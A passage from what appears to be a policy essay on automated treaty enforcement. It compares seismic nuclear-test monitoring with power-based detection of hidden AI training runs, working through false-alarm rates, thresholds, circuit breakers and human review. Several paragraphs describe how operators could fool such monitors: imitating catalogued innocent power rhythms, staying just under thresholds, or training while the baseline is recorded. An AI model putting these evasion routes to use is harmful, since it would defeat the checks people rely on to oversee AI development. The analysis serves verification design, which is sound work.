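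Raising the threshold in proportion, to 30 matches, would more than solve this problem, reducing the expected number of false alarms to 0.25 per million people. But a real violator would have to leave twice as many traces to be flagged, and the false alarm rate would be this low only if the indicators were independent. If they came in groups of five that always matched together, the system would flag about 17,000 innocent people even at the higher threshold. Satellite images, purchases and messages about the same construction project could be correlated in this way.

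States may also refuse to supply more data. Daley argues that the same analysis that detects a violation can reveal military and commercial secrets, so a more capable monitor may give governments more reason to restrict its access.

### A ladder of thresholds

The parties could give each response its own threshold and false-alarm budget, since a mistaken question does much less harm than mistaken sanctions. The budgets in this table are invented. The detection column uses the bell-curve detector, and the last column uses the rule of three.

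| Response | False alarms allowed | Rate per innocent event | Tests that reach the threshold | Error-free record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 36 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 1 month |
| Inspection | 1 a year | 1 in 36,000 | 15% | 3 years |
| Reversible penalty | 1 a decade | 1 in 360,000 | 6% | 30 years |
| Severe penalty | 1 a century | 1 in 3.6 million | 2% | 300 years |

The existing archive holds about 22 years of events at the current rate, which is enough to check the thresholds for queries and inspections. By about 2032, it could be long enough to check the threshold for reversible penalties, if the enforcer made no mistakes on the whole record and its designers had used none of it. The threshold for severe penalties cannot realistically be checked this way.

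The table assumes that every response depends on the seismic score alone, but queries and inspections produce new evidence. If inspectors visit one innocent state a year and wrongly find against one in ten, they meet the budget of one false reversible penalty a decade. To show that inspectors do at least this well, testers need about 30 inspections of innocent sites without a mistake, which they could get from practice inspections within a few years. The practice inspections would have to include difficult sites, such as mines with recent blasts, because real alarms would send inspectors to innocent sites of this kind.

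Automatic penalties are easiest to justify for conduct that both sides can observe, such as missing a deadline to answer a query, refusing entry to inspectors or cutting off a station's data. The enforcer would not have to infer whether an explosion was nuclear. It could still make mistakes, such as when a power failure shut down a station, but these failures are common enough for the parties to estimate how often they occur. But a state that hid a test well could avoid these penalties by answering every query on time and admitting the inspectors.

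A reversible penalty might suspend a state's voting rights or withhold a deposit the state paid when it joined. If the enforcer was wrong, the parties could restore the rights or return the deposit with compensation. Under the cost rule, compensation that halves the harm of a false penalty halves the likelihood ratio needed to justify the penalty. A temporary penalty may not be reversible in this sense, because a company that loses its export markets for a year may never get them back.

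### Publishing the rule

States can hardly agree to penalties under a rule they have not seen, and a state that wants to appeal has to know why the enforcer flagged it. The rule must therefore be public and understandable. That can mean giving up some accuracy, because the most accurate of the filters by Cohen and colleagues was a random forest, whose decisions are hard to explain.

Publishing the rule also helps violators, which is why Cohen and colleagues left out location. A list of known innocent sources creates a similar risk. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that monitors could catalogue each data centre's harmless power rhythms, as physicists catalogue instrument noise when searching for gravitational waves. But they warn that an operator who knew the list could imitate a rhythm on it.

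Secrecy is weak protection, however, because the rule may leak or a state may work it out from past decisions. It is safer to test the rule against an opponent who knows it. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specifications. Against the strongest disguise they tried, the detector caught 87% of simulated training runs within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

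Daley suggests a compromise for testing. The parties would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to consider, and independent groups would replicate the results. A panel that both sides trusted would run the most sensitive tests and publish its conclusions and margins of error but not its methods.

The same division could work for the enforcer. The parties could publish the evidence it uses, its thresholds and its measured error rates, while keeping the full software in the panel's custody. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, so an accused state could confirm nobody had altered it. Randomly inspecting a few events below the threshold would make it riskier for a state to keep its violations just under it.

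### Automatic penalties or human decisions

Credibility is the main argument for automatic penalties. In the small inspection game, the right commitment cut the enforcer's losses to about a tenth. Automation would also stop members of the CTBT's Executive Council from blocking inspections by abstaining.

Software can impose only some penalties by itself, such as keeping a deposit or letting a chip's licence expire. Trade sanctions need customs officers, and a government could order its officers to ignore the enforcer. Governments could therefore still block such penalties, but only after the enforcer had decided on them. A state that did this would at least have to break an agreement openly, which is harder than abstaining in a vote.

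Speed is another advantage, though its value depends on the treaty. Daley points out that discovering a prohibited training run after the developer has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Responding to a nuclear test is usually less urgent, and the United States took more than five years to accuse China over the June 2020 event.

One reason to leave the decision to humans is that seismic events can have causes the model doesn't include. An automated enforcer calibrated on data from North Korea's test site before September 2017 would have treated almost any event there as a nuclear test, and its false-alarm rate would have jumped once earthquakes became common. Seismologists could investigate why the pattern had changed.

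Correlated errors are also more dangerous when penalties are automatic, because one software fault could penalise many states before anyone noticed. The enforcer could reduce this risk with a circuit breaker that suspends all penalties if four or more queries go out on the same day, until people have looked for a common cause. With a budget of 36 false queries a year, four or more would fall on the same day by chance only about once in 750 years. Aftershocks of a large earthquake could also trip the breaker, and a tester might take advantage of the suspension. The enforcer should therefore keep recording events and sending queries during a suspension, and impose any justified penalties later.

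People make mistakes too. In 1997, American officials mistakenly complained to Moscow about the Kara Sea earthquake. One mistaken complaint in about three decades is a higher rate than one a century, although a complaint is much milder than sanctions. Nobody has tested governments' judgement on 10.8 million innocent events either. But outside seismologists could challenge the accusation, and the CIA withdrew it within three months. An appeal against an automatic penalty would need people with the authority to overrule the enforcer and access to evidence it lacked.

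The enforcer could reasonably send queries automatically, and inspections could go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, as some CTBT negotiators wanted. Reversible penalties could also start automatically but lapse after a short period unless people confirmed them. Severe penalties should need a human decision, because nobody could show in advance that the software was accurate enough to impose them alone. This makes the threat of severe penalties somewhat less credible, and governments are already most reluctant to act at that level.

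### A limit on large training runs

Daley's agreement on declaring large training runs shows how these thresholds would work for AI. Suppose the parties monitor 500 data centres whose operators say they only run finished models for users, but the operator of one centre secretly trains a large model there for 30 days each year.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Kimpson and colleagues published some simulated rates in October. Their method judges readings in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. At 500 data centres, it would produce about 526,000 false alarms a year. The hidden run would add about 8,300 true alarms if the operator did not disguise it, so 1.6% of all alarms would be true.

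Kimpson and colleagues also combine the windows into a verdict on a whole run. For each window they calculate p, which is roughly the share of innocent windows that look at least as much like training, and then

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

For innocent windows, e averages 1. The method keeps a running product of e across windows and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, an innocent data centre has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

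This seems to keep false alarms from accumulating over repeated tests, but only if nobody restarts the test. Although e averages 1 over innocent windows, most of them give a lower value, so the product shrinks. After one innocent day, the product would typically be around 10⁻²⁴, so a training run that began then could go unnoticed for a long time. Monitors therefore have to restart the test regularly, and each restart adds a small risk of a false alarm.

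If the test restarts every day, monitoring 500 data centres takes 182,500 tests a year. At the designed false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 180 of them would give false alarms. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 innocent days produced false alarms, which corresponds to about 270 a year. An undisguised training run would set off the alarm almost every day for a month, so 10% to 14% of daily alarms would be true. That share is far higher than the 0.26% in the nuclear example because a training run lasts for weeks, which gives the monitors many chances to detect it.

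Requiring alarms on five days in a row would remove nearly all the random errors, but not false alarms caused by innocent work with a steady rhythm, such as processing a large batch of requests, which Kimpson and colleagues say could resemble training. If one data centre in 1,000 did such work for a week each year, the system would still make a false accusation every two years, 50 times the rate allowed for severe penalties.

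Measurements on real hardware have only begun. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current one AI chip drew during permitted work and used a monitor to flag any departure from that pattern. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Detection is much easier to check here than under the test ban, because researchers can start a training run whenever they like. With 188 successes out of 188, the detection probability for this chip and this way of hiding training is above 98% with 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate between one every 1.6 hours and one every two weeks.

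At the observed rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large training run uses many chips at once, so the verifier could wait for many of them to raise alarms together, but a harmless software update might also affect all the chips at once. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That failure is obvious, but if an operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the permitted work, the monitor may miss later training without raising false alarms that would reveal the problem.

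None of these sensors can detect training at a site the monitors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before other controls do. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and searching for them means checking many more buildings, just as lowering the seismic detection limit picks up more earthquakes.

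Automatic enforcement could still work for the mildest responses. If each daily alarm led to a one-day pause at the data centre while inspectors checked it, 180 to 270 false alarms a year across all sites would cause an average site to lose about half a day, or 0.1% to 0.15% of its annual computing time. That loss may be acceptable for the sake of stopping a hidden run early, provided that essential services could move to other sites during the pause.

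A ban on buying new chips would be much harder to automate. Showing that a system met a limit of one false ban a century would again take 300 years of error-free operation, but data centres change their chips and software every few years, so a false-alarm rate measured on one generation of equipment might not apply to the next.
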